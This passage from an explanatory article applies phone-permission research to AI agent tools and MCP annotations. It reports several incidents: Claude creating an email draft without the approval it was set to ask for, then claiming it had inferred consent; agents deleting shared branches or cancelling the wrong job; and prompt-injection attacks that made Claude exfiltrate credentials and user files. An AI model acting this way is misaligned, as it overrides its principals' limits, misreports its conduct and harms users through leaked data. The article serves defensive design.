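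1. Can the user undo the action with minimal effort? If so, grant access automatically.
2. If an app abused the permission, would it just be an annoyance? If so, grant access automatically.
3. Did the user initiate the request? If so, use a control that the platform runs, such as a picker, a button or a screen for reviewing a message before it goes out.
4. Can the user alter the action, for example by choosing a few photos instead of all of them? If so, use a platform-run control here too.
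5. Does the action have to work without the user's immediate approval? If so, ask at installation. If not, show a prompt during use.

Systems that grant permissions automatically should record what apps do with them. If an app changes the wallpaper, for example, the user should be able to see which app did it and change it back.

The researchers combined the permissions of several phone platforms into a list of 83, surveyed 3,115 smartphone users about severity, and assigned each permission by these rules:

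| Way of granting access | Share of the 83 permissions |
|---|---|
| Automatically | 55% |
| Through a platform-run control | 23% |
| By a prompt during use | 16% |
| At installation | 6% |

They then checked the 20 most popular free iPhone apps and estimated that users would see an average of one prompt for every four apps. That is few enough to make habituation unlikely. But the researchers made the assignments themselves and didn't test the resulting system on users.

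### Four agent tools

The same questions give different answers for four tools that an agent might use:

| Tool | What settles the choice | Way of granting access |
|---|---|---|
| Search notes | The user can choose which notes to share | A picker for notebooks |
| Draft an email that the user then sends | The user can delete the draft | Automatic for the draft, then a send button |
| Delete records | Whether the user can easily restore them | Automatic if so, otherwise a review screen |
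| Make a scheduled payment | The user can change the terms at first, but later payments must run without them | A review screen, then approval in advance |

Automatic access to notes is risky even though searching them changes nothing, because the user can't take back a private note once it has reached a model or another company's server. `readOnlyHint: true` would accurately describe the search tool, but it doesn't cover privacy. A picker would let the user share a recipe notebook but not one with passwords.

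Drafting an email is easy to undo, provided that the tool can't also send it. `destructiveHint: false` fits a drafting tool because it only adds a draft. A tool that sends email could arguably carry the same hint, since it only adds a message to somebody's inbox, but the sender usually can't get that message back. The hint separates adding from overwriting, which doesn't quite answer the first question.

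Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested a drafting tool in Anthropic's chatbot Claude with the permission set to "Needs approval". Claude created a draft without asking and, when questioned, claimed to have inferred permission from the request. The 2012 procedure doesn't require a prompt for a draft, so little harm was done, but the setting indicated that Claude would ask. The only way the researchers found to prevent such exceptions was to revoke access to the tool.

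Deleting records may be harmless if the service keeps them in a trash folder for a month, but `destructiveHint: true` doesn't show whether it does. If deletion is permanent, the host application should list the records and let the user exclude some. It can do this on its own only if the tool call names the records. If the call asks the server to delete everything from before 2024, the host application has to trust the server to provide the list.

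A scheduled payment needs approval both for the setup and for the later payments. When the user sets up a rent payment, a review screen can show the recipient, amount and dates. The later payments must go out even if the user is asleep, so the user must approve them in advance, ideally only for that recipient and up to a maximum amount. `idempotentHint` helps the host application tell whether it can safely retry after a lost connection or might pay twice. None of the hints covers the amount or whether the user can cancel.

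### Whether the user asked for it

The third question is much harder for agents than for phones. A phone user starts an action by tapping a button, which the platform can observe if it draws the button itself, whereas an agent user writes a sentence and the model decides what to do about it. Tool annotations can't help, because the server's developer writes them before the user has asked for anything.

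The host application has the user's messages but must interpret them. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

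An early version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The rate is imprecise because there were only 52 cases, but the misses suggest that working out what the user authorized is harder than spotting a risky command.

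Even a user's explicit request may not reflect what the user wants. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine instructions. Without the employee realizing it, one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

A platform-run control gives the host application better evidence of what the user approved, because someone who reads a finished email and presses "Send" has approved that email, whatever their original request meant.

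### Developers, administrators and company policy

One objection to applying the phone studies to agents is that agent users often know more than the general public. Anthropic defended Claude Code's original prompts by arguing that the tool's average user is a developer who can read shell commands and understands what they delete. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey did know which kinds of request deserve suspicion.

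But expertise helps only if people use it. Wu and colleagues found that, for six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems gave approval without close review more often than other developers did. Developers of such systems have good reason to be careful and presumably know enough to recognize many bad requests.

Anthropic doesn't expect other office workers to judge shell commands, and argues that administrators should set fixed limits for them. In Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, administrators can restrict which folders people share with the agent and decide which local MCP servers to enable. Fixed limits suit decisions that don't depend on the situation, such as which servers a company trusts or whether an agent may ever delete customer records. An administrator can consider such a rule once, without a prompt interrupting a task. Yan's participants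 wrote rules for themselves and could postpone nearly every decision, so their results don't count against having administrators set limits.

But an administrator can't know in advance which branches a particular employee will mean. Rules can also allow more than their author intended. Claude Cowork's list of approved addresses included Anthropic's service, which the agent needs to run. A security researcher showed that a malicious file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's account at that address. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credentials. Asking the user to approve the upload probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the address would have looked legitimate.
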